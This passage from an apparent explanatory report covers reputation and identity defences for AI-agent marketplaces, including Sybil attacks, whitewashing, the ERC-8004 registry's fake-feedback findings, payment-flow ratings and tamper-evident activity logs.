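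Friedman and Resnick prefer free identifiers that can't be replaced. An intermediary issues each person at most one for each "social arena", such as an auction site. Ordinary identifiers remain available, but nobody cooperates with people who use them. Taking the irreplaceable identifier is therefore a commitment, because its holder can't escape a bad record and keep trading. Others can trust newcomers from the start, and cooperation returns to the level of a market with permanent names.

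The intermediary has to know who has already applied, but it doesn't need to know which name each applicant uses. A blind signature makes this possible. Friedman and Resnick compare it to signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the signer never reads. For the second manufacturer, the steps would be roughly as follows.

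1. Its software makes a new pair of keys. The public key will be its name in the chip market.
2. The software hides the public key by multiplying it by a random factor, and signs the request with the company's real identity.
3. The intermediary checks who is asking and confirms that it has never issued this company an identifier for this market. It then signs the hidden key and sends it back.
4. The software removes the random factor, which leaves the public key with a valid signature from the intermediary.

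An example with small numbers shows why the signature is still valid after step 4. Suppose every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The intermediary signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, because cubing undoes the signing. The manufacturer's new name is 5. It picks the random number 2, multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7. The intermediary returns 7⁷, which leaves 28. The manufacturer divides 28 by 2 to get 14. Cubing 14 gives 2,744, which leaves 5, so 14 is a valid signature on a name that the intermediary never saw. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret exponent (7 in this example) from the published numbers (3 and 33).

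The intermediary can still guess who holds a new name if it appears minutes after a request, so applicants should wait a random time before using it. A cheat can also persuade other people to apply for names and lend them to him. In a broader arena, a bad record follows its holder to more places, but others can also connect more of what the holder does.

This design would fix the main weakness of pairwise pseudonyms for agent markets, because every supplier in a market would know the manufacturer by the same name. But because the intermediary signs blindly, nobody can tell a court which company is behind the name, so the scheme would support a reputation system without making anyone legally answerable. The scheme also depends on how the intermediary counts applicants, since an owner with five subsidiaries might receive five names.

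### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In the examples so far, a new agent and an established one gain the same amount by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* considers the more realistic case in which a better reputation brings in more business, and so more money to steal. Its model treats reputation as capital with a level F and a maturity M, each between 0 and 1. Together, these determine the volume v of business that customers entrust to the agent. In each round, the agent chooses between two actions.

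- Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of volume, minus the cost of the quality that the agent delivers. Higher quality raises F in later rounds.
- Cashing in takes a share θ of the entrusted volume, once. The agent then pays a re-entry cost and starts again with a poor reputation.

A better reputation therefore gives an agent more to lose and more to take. When each deal changes a reputation only slightly and there are no deposits, temptation grows with reputation if

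θ > f/(1 − β),

where β is the discount factor. The left side is what the agent can take from one unit of volume. The right side is what the agent would earn in fees on that unit if it stayed honest for ever. If the right side is larger, a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. The condition shows only the direction of the effect. Whether a particular agent gains by cheating also depends on the re-entry cost and on what its new identity can earn.

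In the paper's standard example, an honest agent earns a 6% fee, while a cheat can take 70%. With a discount factor of 0.95, honest fees are worth 1.2 per unit of volume, more than the 0.7 from cheating, so reputation deters it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6, and the most reputable agents are the most tempted to cheat.

Consider a simplified version in which reputations change only when an agent cheats, and let the busiest possible agent have a volume of 1. At β = 0.9, an agent with volume v can earn 0.6v by staying honest. Cheating and starting again under a new identity brings 0.7v, minus 0.05 for re-entry, plus about 0.005 from the new identity's small business. Cheating therefore earns more once v exceeds about 0.45, so small agents stay honest but those with about half the top volume or more cheat and leave. Cheating would be even more attractive to an established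 agent if new identities could rebuild their reputations.

A deposit changes both sides of the choice. Suppose the agent has to deposit a share κ of its volume and forfeits it when it cheats. It can then gain only θ − κ per unit. But the deposit could have earned a return a elsewhere, so honest work earns only f − aκ. Temptation now grows with reputation if

θ − κ > (f − aκ)/(1 − β).

With a return of 3% and a deposit of 10% of volume, the agent in the example earns 0.57v from honest work at volume v, and 0.6v minus about 0.045 from cheating. The temptation to cheat still grows with reputation, but cheating would pay only above a volume of 1.5, which no agent can reach. The deposit can be far smaller than the 70% that the agent could take because the prospect of losing future business also deters cheating.

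Larger deposits are not always better. If the money has very good uses elsewhere (a > 1 − β), a larger deposit can make cheating relatively more attractive to a busy agent, although in the simplified version it never turns an honest agent into a cheat. *Tempting the Agent* finds that a larger required deposit also leads honest agents to put less effort into their work, because additional business is worth less to them. A market should therefore set the deposit no higher than it needs to be to deter cheating.

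In the model's numerical results, cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat has to start again with no record than when it keeps its name and part of its record. A market that barely lowers the reputation of an agent with a long record after one fraud may therefore deter cheating less than one that expels cheats but lets them whitewash by returning under new identities.

### Scores that invented praise can't raise

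In 2002, John Douceur showed that nobody can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination (summarised in Prost, 2026, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*). A distant party can only test what an identity can do, such as solve a hard puzzle. An owner with enough computers can pass the test under many identities, and if the tests take place one after another, a single computer may be enough.

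Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if an agent's score depends only on the pattern of reports, and not on who the parties are. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their own standing by adding false identities.

If a reputation function is symmetric, meaning that it scores agents only by their position in the graph of who praised whom, the owner of a low-scoring agent can obtain a top score by copying the whole graph. Suppose the best agent scores 90 and agent 4471 scores 20. 4471's owner creates a double of every agent in the market and has the doubles praise one another exactly as the originals did. The graph now has two identical halves, so the function must give the best agent and its double the same score. No other symmetric function would prevent this, because nothing in the graph distinguishes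 the originals from the copies.

Scores can avoid this result if they start from a party known to be real. In a flow-based score, trust flows from a starting point, such as the buyer, through the reports, and each report can carry only a limited amount. Suppose the buyer trusts a courier company up to 10, and the courier company trusts 4471 up to 3. If there is no other route, 4471 scores 3. The doubles score nothing, because no report leads from the real half of the drawing to the copied half. If 4471 vouches for its fifty invented customers, none of them can score more than 3 either, because all their trust has to pass through the courier company's report on 4471.

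Each of the fifty could still have a score of 3 if the system calculated their scores separately. Advogato, a website for free-software developers, avoided this by dividing one flow among all accounts, which limited how many false ones it could accept. Trusted starting points are not enough by themselves. EigenTrust, a well-known score for file-sharing networks, relies on participants that everyone trusts in advance, but Prost lists it as not Sybil-proof.

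Flow-based scores also bring back the penalty on newcomers, because an honest newcomer scores zero if no trusted agent knows it. If all buyers use the same starting points, whoever chooses them has a great deal of power. The protection also assumes that few real agents vouch for false ones. Prost cites research in which attacks at the edge of a network defeated some methods that rely on this assumption. AI agents could make it easy to get such vouching, since an owner could have each false identity complete small honest orders until its partners trust it.

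Prost's proposal combines several signals and counts only the weakest, so an account has to score well on all of them. In simulations with synthetic data, networks of false identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but honest accounts' ranks matched their quality less closely.

### What one more identity costs

A registry that can't recognise false identities can try to make them expensive. Websites do this by asking for a phone number with each new account. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when one number can serve several accounts. Suppose a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account costs a further c. Setting up g accounts costs g(K + c) if each has its own number, but K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc if they share numbers, where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number.

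Reusing a SIM card lowers the cost of each new account, as prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts show. A verification code for one account cost $0.14. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 and could verify at least five accounts. An email address and the solution to a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out software) added $0.0057 per account. With separate codes, 60 accounts would cost $8.74, but with twelve shared SIM cards they would cost between $2.02 and $5.38. A defender who assumed that attackers bought a separate code for each account would overestimate the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. An attacker with room left on a SIM card could add another account for about half a cent.

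These prices are too old to show what an attack costs today, but the comparison of remedies doesn't depend much on their age. At the higher SIM price, raising the price of codes by one cent would have cost honest users a cent and attackers nothing, because attackers bought SIM cards instead. A limit of three accounts per number would have raised the attackers' cost from $5.38 to $8.74 at no cost to an honest user with one account. People who legitimately need several accounts on one number would bear some of the burden, which Maleki and colleagues do not model.

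Their second case is Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Tor limits how many of its volunteer servers can share an internet address, and in 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. To run a quarter of the servers that hold its directory of hidden sites, an attacker would have needed 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. They calculate that this cut the cost of the attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with a server. They don't claim that anyone exploited the change.

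Agents can share a server, a payment account and even a registered company, so a registry that requires one of these should also limit how many identities each one can support, as Drake's draft standard does with security chips.

### What each remedy stops and who bears the cost

Proof of personhood is stricter than charging for identities, because it ties each identity to a human being. At a "pseudonym party", for example, everyone has to turn up in person at the same time, so nobody can collect two identities. But a firm that runs 1,000 honest agents doesn't have 1,000 people to send, so its agents would have to share the identities of a few people. A dishonest firm could pay people to attend on its behalf.

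If each agent is bound to a verified principal, a registry can count principals rather than agents. It can then ignore praise for agent 4471 from fifty customers whose credentials all lead back to 4471's manufacturer, and apply complaints about 4471 to the manufacturer's next agent, 4472. The manufacturer can still escape its record by setting up another company. This takes more time and money than making a new key, and it leaves records that can be traced, but it may be profitable when the fraud is large.

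| Remedy | Effect on whitewashing | Effect on Sybil attacks | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor terms for newcomers | Deters it if each identity pays separately | Makes each identity more expensive | Honest newcomers, especially short-lived agents |
| Fee for each identity | Deters cheats that gain less than the fee and the lost business | Deters attacks in which each identity earns less than the fee | Traders with little money or few deals |
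| Limit on identities per resource | Little, if the cheat can buy another resource | Stops attackers from spreading the cost | Owners who need several identities |
| Flow-based scores | A new name starts without trust | Limit what false identities can score | Newcomers whom no trusted party knows |
| Proof of personhood | Stops it while each person has only one identity | Forces the attacker to recruit people | People who can't or won't take part |
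| One irreplaceable name per market | Stops it within that market | Leaves one name per applicant | Applicants, who must identify themselves once |
| Verified principal | Stops it unless the owner sets up a new company | Exposes identities with the same principal | Small traders, and anyone who needs privacy |

Which of these a market can use depends on who governs it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. Under agreed rules, an operator can admit only verified principals, and so provide the authority that Douceur's result requires.

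On open infrastructure, a seller can still ask for a credential, but nobody can require every agent to have one. Preventing cheating then depends mostly on dues, fees and deposits, which protect a deal only if an agent would gain less by cheating than it would lose by giving up its identity. A $5 registration fee and a few weeks of slow business might keep an agent honest on a $20 order, but they would not protect the $14,000 order for memory chips.

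## What happened in an open reputation registry for AI agents

A large, ungoverned public registry for AI agents has existed since 29 January 2026. It follows the ERC-8004 standard, which people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed in August 2025, according to Singh (2026). Anyone can register an agent, almost anyone can rate it, and nobody checks identities. The registry therefore gives some idea of what happens to reputation when identities are nearly free.

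The registry runs on Ethereum and several other blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single party can quietly change old entries. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, make the entries, and whoever requests an entry pays a small fee known as gas. People and agents act through addresses, which work like accounts. Whoever holds an address's private key controls it, and anyone can create as many addresses as they like.

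### Three registries and no official score

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The token has an optional link to a registration file outside the blockchain, which describes the agent and lists its services and where to reach them. If the second manufacturer sold agent 4471's token, the ledger would show the change of owner, but not a sale of the private key.

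Each feedback record in the reputation registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a value, the number of decimal places in that value, and up to two tags that say what the value measures. The first manufacturer's agent might give agent 4471 a value of 9,750 with two decimal places and the tag "successRate", meaning 97.5%. It could also link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke their feedback later, but the record stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply. The contract prevents an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but anyone else can.

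The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the result.

None of the three produces an official reputation. The contract can average an agent's feedback, but whoever requests the average must specify which reviewers to count. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the text of the standard, warns that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks. It leaves agent scoring, networks of auditors and insurance pools to outside services, and does not cover payments. The designers wanted a minimal public record that others could build on.

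### Many registrations, few working agents

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. By then the registry had 173,473 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
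| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The count in the second row covers every service that a valid file declares, whether or not anything answers at its address, although the paper's abstract describes these services as live. The share of working agents may therefore be even lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain, share a single description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent".

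Some of these empty registrations are harmless. The platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, presumably those of its users. But the registry doesn't distinguish a cheat's spare identities from names reserved in good faith.

The registry has grown a good deal since May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities by October. That count may include identities on other blockchains, and it does not show how many of the agents work.

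On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file when the study ended, so they had no public description and there was no way to reach them.

### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new address holds no money, so someone has to fund it before it can pay for its first feedback record. Xiong and colleagues traced the first transfer into each reviewer's address. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, they assigned both B and C to A. They flagged reviewers who traced back to the same funder as Sybils, and they linked groups across blockchains when the same address had funded both groups.

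| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with some feedback left after its removal | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

A shared funder is only circumstantial evidence. Strangers may have the same first funder if they withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange into new addresses, or if a platform gives them a little money for gas. Xiong and colleagues don't describe any step that removes exchanges. The test also misses owners who fund each address separately. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody has checked them against reviewers whose owners are known.

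In the largest cases, the similarity in reviewers' behaviour is unlikely to be a coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one address had funded 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents. These records made up about three quarters of all feedback on that chain, and 73% of them had a score of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The main test excludes addresses funded by a smart contract, so this group appeared only in a separate analysis.

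The purpose of this feedback is less clear. On Ethereum it looks like ordinary score inflation. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged part lowered the median agent's score by 11 points, and by about 16 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which a buyer would be most likely to choose. On BNB Smart Chain, removing it raised scores by a median of 9 points, so it was probably not meant to promote those agents. On Base, removing it made almost no difference. Xiong and colleagues describe the pattern as automated "reputation seeding", but they did not study whether any buyer relied on the scores or lost money.

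### Four conditions that the scores fail

Even without the flagged reviewers, the average would be a poor guide. Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions it must meet when some participants are dishonest, and find that it meets none.

Averaging an agent's records is meaningful only if they measure the same thing on the same scale. But the standard lets reviewers record anything from a star rating to a response time or a month's revenue. An agent with a 95 for personality, a 1 for being reachable (1 means yes) and 1,600 for its revenue in dollars would have a meaningless average of about 565. Comparing only records with the same tag is only a partial fix. On Ethereum, the tag "review" has a median of 4, but a quarter of its values are 86 or more, apparently because some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100.

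A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the score as they please. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so a single record is enough. If an agent has n records with an average of m, one more record with the value

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. One record of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

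Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by adding perfect scores. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four scores of 100 to reach 90. This is easy because most agents have so few ratings. For tags that seem to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one perfect score to reach 90, and at least 68% needed five or fewer.

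Each record should also reflect a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of records, depending on the blockchain, included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments in the form used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as it requests it. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made any such payment, to anyone, though some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way. Anyone can claim a payment in a record, because nobody checks. On Base, records that claimed one were no more reliable than records without any evidence. In both groups, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers.

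Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than it can earn. The median cost of one feedback record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Fifty false reviews on Base would therefore cost about 14 cents plus the cost of funding the addresses, compared with $37.50 for fifty invented sales in the earlier marketplace example. The median agent on Base with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a record. The comparison is loose because past income isn't what an attacker stands to gain, but the $0.70 also shows how little money was at stake in the registry's first months.

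An agent's score on one blockchain did not help predict its score on another either. For the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were essentially uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Can the registry be repaired?

The standard's designers intended buyers to choose which reviewers to count, and a buyer that counts only firms it already knows can ignore any number of invented reviewers. A defender of the standard could therefore argue that Xiong and colleagues tested something its designers never offered. Xiong and colleagues accept that the openness is deliberate, but reply that the outside services meant to judge reviewers did not yet exist and would have to work from the same doubtful records. The validation registry, which was supposed to provide stronger evidence for expensive work, had no confirmed deployment on the three blockchains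 during the study, so its value remains untested.

They recommend several changes:

- a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide idle registrations and give them no reputation;
- a fixed unit and range for each tag, and one tag for an overall rating;
- a median or trimmed average instead of a plain one, with a limit on how much each reviewer counts (one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times);
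- feedback that refers to a payment or task which the contract can verify, or at least a separate count of records with and without such evidence;
- a cost for feedback that rises with its influence, such as a deposit that the reviewer can lose;
- a limit on the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder or the same verified identity.

Nobody has tested these measures together, and some would do little alone. A median resists manipulation only while honest reviewers write more than half of the records, and on two of the three chains flagged reviewers wrote over 90%. An owner can satisfy a payment requirement by buying from its own agent, as sellers could on eBay. Grouping reviewers by funder would push attackers to fund addresses separately, and honest reviewers who funded their addresses from the same exchange might have to share a single vote. Limits per verified identity look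 more promising, but they would need someone to verify identities, which the open registry was meant to avoid.

Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after hearing back. They don't report what the team said or whether it plans to adopt any of the changes.

### Ratings from payments

Another approach is to ignore what reviewers write and look at whom they pay. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a rating based only on past x402 payments. They did the work at Circle Research. Circle issues USDC, the dollar-backed digital currency used for most x402 payments, so the company gains if agents trade this way.

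Like other flow-based scores, Anduin needs a starting point that an attacker can't invent, and it uses the buyer's own past payments. Suppose the first manufacturer's agent has paid a price-data service $4 and now needs a translation service. Another buyer has paid the same data service $8 and a translation service $8. This gives a chain of four parties:

manufacturer – $4 – data service – $8 – other buyer – $8 – translation service

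If each payment is a pipe of that width, the translation service's rating is the maximum flow that can reach it from the manufacturer. Here the rating is 4, the width of the narrowest pipe. If there are several chains, their flows add up, limited by the width of any pipes they share.

Suppose a swindler sets up its own translation service and an invented buyer. The invented buyer can pay the translation service $1,000 at almost no cost, since the money stays with the swindler. But to connect with the manufacturer, it also has to pay the data service, which belongs to someone else. If it pays $1 there, the swindler's rating can't exceed 1. The limit is the same if fifty invented buyers pay the data service $1 between them. Ramji and colleagues prove that the rating never exceeds what the attacker has paid to services that the real buyer already uses.

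Under plain maximum flow, no rating can exceed the total the buyer has spent, so the manufacturer would give the same rating of 4 to any service with a flow of at least $4. Such ties at the limit were common in the data. An amplified version keeps the attacker's limit but widens the buyer's pipe in proportion to the number of other buyers who have paid both services. If a second buyer had paid each service $1, the manufacturer's pipe would widen from 4 to 8, and the translation service's rating would rise to 8.

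To test the ratings, Ramji and colleagues took 90 days of payments up to 21 June 2026 and looked at 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. They checked how often each method had ranked that provider first. They then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put a worthless service first, or in the top ten, on all 813 buyers' lists.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
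|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers who paid the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of those buyers who share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The amplified version predicts about as well as the simple count in the second row and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Manipulating it costs $8,259, or 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent, but an attacker would probably not target all of them. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on its list would cost $291, or 2.3% of that. The attacker buys real services from honest providers, so the true cost is lower if it can use or resell them.

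The rating also treats a payment as a recommendation. A buyer who paid and received nothing counts as much as a satisfied buyer who doesn't return, and 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment. A provider that cheats each new customer once could keep a good rating for as long as the old payments count. The test can't detect this because it measures whether the method predicts whom buyers pay next, not whether they get what they paid for. Anduin might therefore help buyers avoid providers that fake their popularity, but it gives providers only a weak reason to deliver.

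It also provides no ratings to a buyer with no payment history. And the proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already pays, but an attacker could first run a cheap, honest service that the buyer pays for.

### Limits on what a buyer can lose

AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, applies the same idea of flow to payments. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a buyer can pay a seller only if links with enough unused trust connect them.

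Suppose two links, each worth 10, connect honest agents to a swindler's identities. The swindler can create thousands more identities and claim links worth 1,000 among them, but every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of the two original links. Honest buyers can therefore have at most 20 at risk with the swindler at any one time.

A payment of 5 would work as follows.

1. The buyer's software finds a chain of links to the seller with at least 5 of unused trust on each.
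2. A smart contract checks the chain, transfers the money and reserves 5 on every link, so that no other payment can use it.
3. If the buyer reports a good result, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth 5 from the buyer to the seller. After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, it only releases the trust. After a bad report, it removes the 5 from every link in the chain for good.

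With this method, a bad deal counts against the seller, unlike with a rating based on payments alone. A new seller can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so the fee rises with the amount that buyers could lose. The link comes from one of several starting agents, which someone has to choose and which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest.

Dishonest buyers can also use bad reports to destroy trust between honest agents along the chain. Zhang and colleagues limit the damage by capping the length of chains and by letting a buyer use trust from honest agents only after it has paid honest sellers. With chains of at most six links, a dishonest buyer that has paid honest sellers $10 can destroy at most $50 of trust.

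In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under a rule that let payments grow with the number of good reviews, it was 10,000 times as large. The first result is mathematically guaranteed, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

It is less clear how many honest payments the system would block. On a network of 1,055 parties, which Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum transfers, the loosest limits they tested let through only 50 of 100 sample payments. For 44 of the 50 blocked payments, no combination of links could have carried the amount. Nearly all payments succeeded in their larger and denser artificial networks, but no one has yet shown that an agent market resembles those networks. The checks also cost about $0.04 to $0.21 for a payment over a single link on Ethereum, while the median x402 payment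 in Anduin's data was one cent.

The limit caps what buyers have at risk at any one moment, but their losses over time can be much larger. If the deadline for feedback is one week and the first manufacturer discovers faulty connectors three weeks after delivery, the contract has already released the trust, and the seller can use it to cheat the next buyer. A longer deadline would catch more faults, but honest sellers would have to wait longer to reuse the trust they need for their next orders.

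## Activity logs and tracing an action to its source

Almost none of the feedback in the ERC-8004 registry came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. A complaint would be stronger evidence if others could check it against a log of what the agent did. The fourth premise, that the record is true, then depends on the log being complete and unaltered.

The proposal to keep activity logs for AI agents goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which assessed three ways to let outsiders see what agents do: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It outlined versions of each that differ in how intrusive and informative they are. Monitoring and logging were meant partly to track effects that appear late or spread widely, such as the faulty connectors that a firm discovers after three weeks.

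Software has an advantage over human employees in record-keeping. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. But agents also work too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, so much of what they record may go unread.

### What happened, who did it and whether it was wrong

A log might show that agent 4471 sent a payment of $14,000 at 9 p.m. Attribution means finding out whose agent it was and who authorised the payment. Even with a perfect log, readers would still have to judge whether the deal was fair.

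*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company may have an accurate entry for a booking and a payment, but to claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents departed from the request. The entries must therefore link the request to each handover and to the purchase, and even then someone has to decide whether "cheap" ruled out that ticket.

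### What an entry has to contain

A log entry can support a reputation only if it records six things. The table uses the second manufacturer's order for memory chips as an example.

| Part of the entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Agent 4471, with its signature | Nobody knows whose record to change |
| Authority | A credential from the manufacturer for orders up to $20,000 | Nobody can tell whether the firm approved the order |
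| Action | Ordered memory chips for $14,000 | Nobody knows what 4471 promised |
| Counterparty | The first manufacturer's agent | Nobody can ask the other side |
| Time | 9:02 pm on 7 October | Nobody can tell whether the credential was still valid |
| Outcome | The chips arrived, but the payment didn't | A broken deal looks like an honest one |

The outcome is the hardest part to record, because the agent often doesn't know it at the time. The sample entry for an action in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft has fields for the other five parts but none for the outcome, which the service at the other end is supposed to record. Similarly, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026), the software company's commercial gateway records which agent requests it allowed or refused, but a full investigation also needs records of the business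 outcome from other applications.

Refusals belong in the log too, so that later partners can distinguish a declined deal from a broken one.

An agent's authority can also change during a job. If the manufacturer raised 4471's limit from $10,000 to $20,000 at noon, a $14,000 order would have exceeded the limit at eleven but not at one o'clock. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore propose logging every permission change in its own type of record, so that an auditor can reconstruct what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

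### How to detect a changed entry

Tamper-evident logs rely on hash functions, which turn any file into a short number called its hash. The same file always has the same hash, and in practice nobody can find a different file with that hash.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the manufacturer secretly changes the third entry, the hash stored in the fourth no longer matches it. Correcting the fourth entry makes the hash in the fifth wrong, and so on to the end of the log. But a computer can rewrite all the later entries in a moment, so the chain protects the log only if somebody else has kept a copy of the latest hash.

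Checking a single entry this way is also cumbersome, because a supplier who wants to confirm the third entry needs all the entries after it. In a log of a million entries, this would be slow and would show the supplier a lot of other people's activity.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The manufacturer hashes each of the eight entries. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this step until one hash, called the root, is left.

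| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R |
| Halves | h1–4, h5–8 |
| Pairs | h1–2, h3–4, h5–6, h7–8 |
| Single entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

If the supplier has the root and a copy of the third entry, the manufacturer can prove that the entry is in the log by sending just three hashes: h4, h1–2 and h5–8.

1. The supplier hashes its copy of the entry to get h3.
2. It joins h3 with h4 and hashes them to get h3–4.
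3. It joins h1–2 with h3–4 and hashes them to get h1–4.
4. It joins h1–4 with h5–8 and hashes them. If the result is R, the entry is in the log exactly as the supplier has it.

Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for about a million entries. The supplier learns nothing about the other entries unless their contents are easy to guess.

The tree can also show that nobody has changed earlier entries. When the log grows from eight entries to sixteen, the old root becomes the hash of the new tree's left half. Anyone who kept the old root can hash it together with the hash of the right half. If the result matches the new root, the first eight entries are unchanged.

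Someone outside the firm has to keep those old roots. Traefik Labs calls such outsiders witnesses, and its founder says they make it possible to challenge a rewritten history even if the operator controls both the log and its signing key. A witness can protect only the records covered by roots it has already seen. The manufacturer might also show its suppliers one root and its auditor another, and nobody would notice unless they compared the two. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want records of important actions to go to an independent public log, or to several if one might be compromised.

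### False entries and missing ones

The proof shows only that the manufacturer's agent made a claim by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, not that the claim was true. If the agent logs "connectors shipped" and ships nothing, all the hashes will still be correct.

A missing entry is even harder to detect. If the manufacturer makes eight deals and logs seven, the tree of seven entries still has a valid root. The manufacturer could also wait a week, see which deals went well and log only those.

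Special hardware can help verify claims about software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open specification, introduced in June 2026, for records that link an agent's actions to the software that ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. A secure processor authenticates each record. This could help catch an owner who kept 4471's reputation but replaced its model with a dishonest one. But the processor can't verify whether a box left the warehouse. The specification's developer, OPAQUE, sells this kind of secure computing, so its claim that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did" warrants some caution.

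### Receipts signed by both sides

Deals between two parties allow a better check, because each party can hold evidence against the other. For the swap of chips and connectors, this could work as follows.

1. Before shipping, both agents sign the same terms and keep a copy.
2. When a lot arrives, the receiving agent signs for it.
3. After inspecting the lot, the receiving firm signs either an acceptance or a complaint, which refers to the original terms.

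If the manufacturer leaves a bad deal out of its log, the other firm can still produce the signed terms. The manufacturer also can't later claim that it promised fewer connectors. A registry could also require agents to number their receipts. If agent 4471's partners hold receipts 17 and 19, receipt 18 should exist too, and two different receipts numbered 17 would suggest that 4471 keeps two separate logs.

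However, one firm always has to sign last. The first firm could receive the connectors and refuse to sign for them, so a missing signature might mean that the supplier never shipped them or that the first firm is lying. A courier that signs at both ends can settle this, though it can confirm only that it delivered a box, not that the box contained working connectors.

Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same idea to whole chains of agents. The user, the agent and the outside service each produce their own records, and the service records the request it received, regardless of what the agent claims to have sent. They admit that this fails if the service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude. Receipts also do not stop Sybil attacks, because two accounts with the same owner can sign any number of receipts for deals that never took place.

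### How often someone has to trace a cheat

Logs don't have to expose every cheat to deter cheating. Let G be the gain from cheating, L the loss to the cheat if someone traces the act to it, and p the chance that this happens. An agent that weighs only these amounts has no reason to cheat if

p × L ≥ G.

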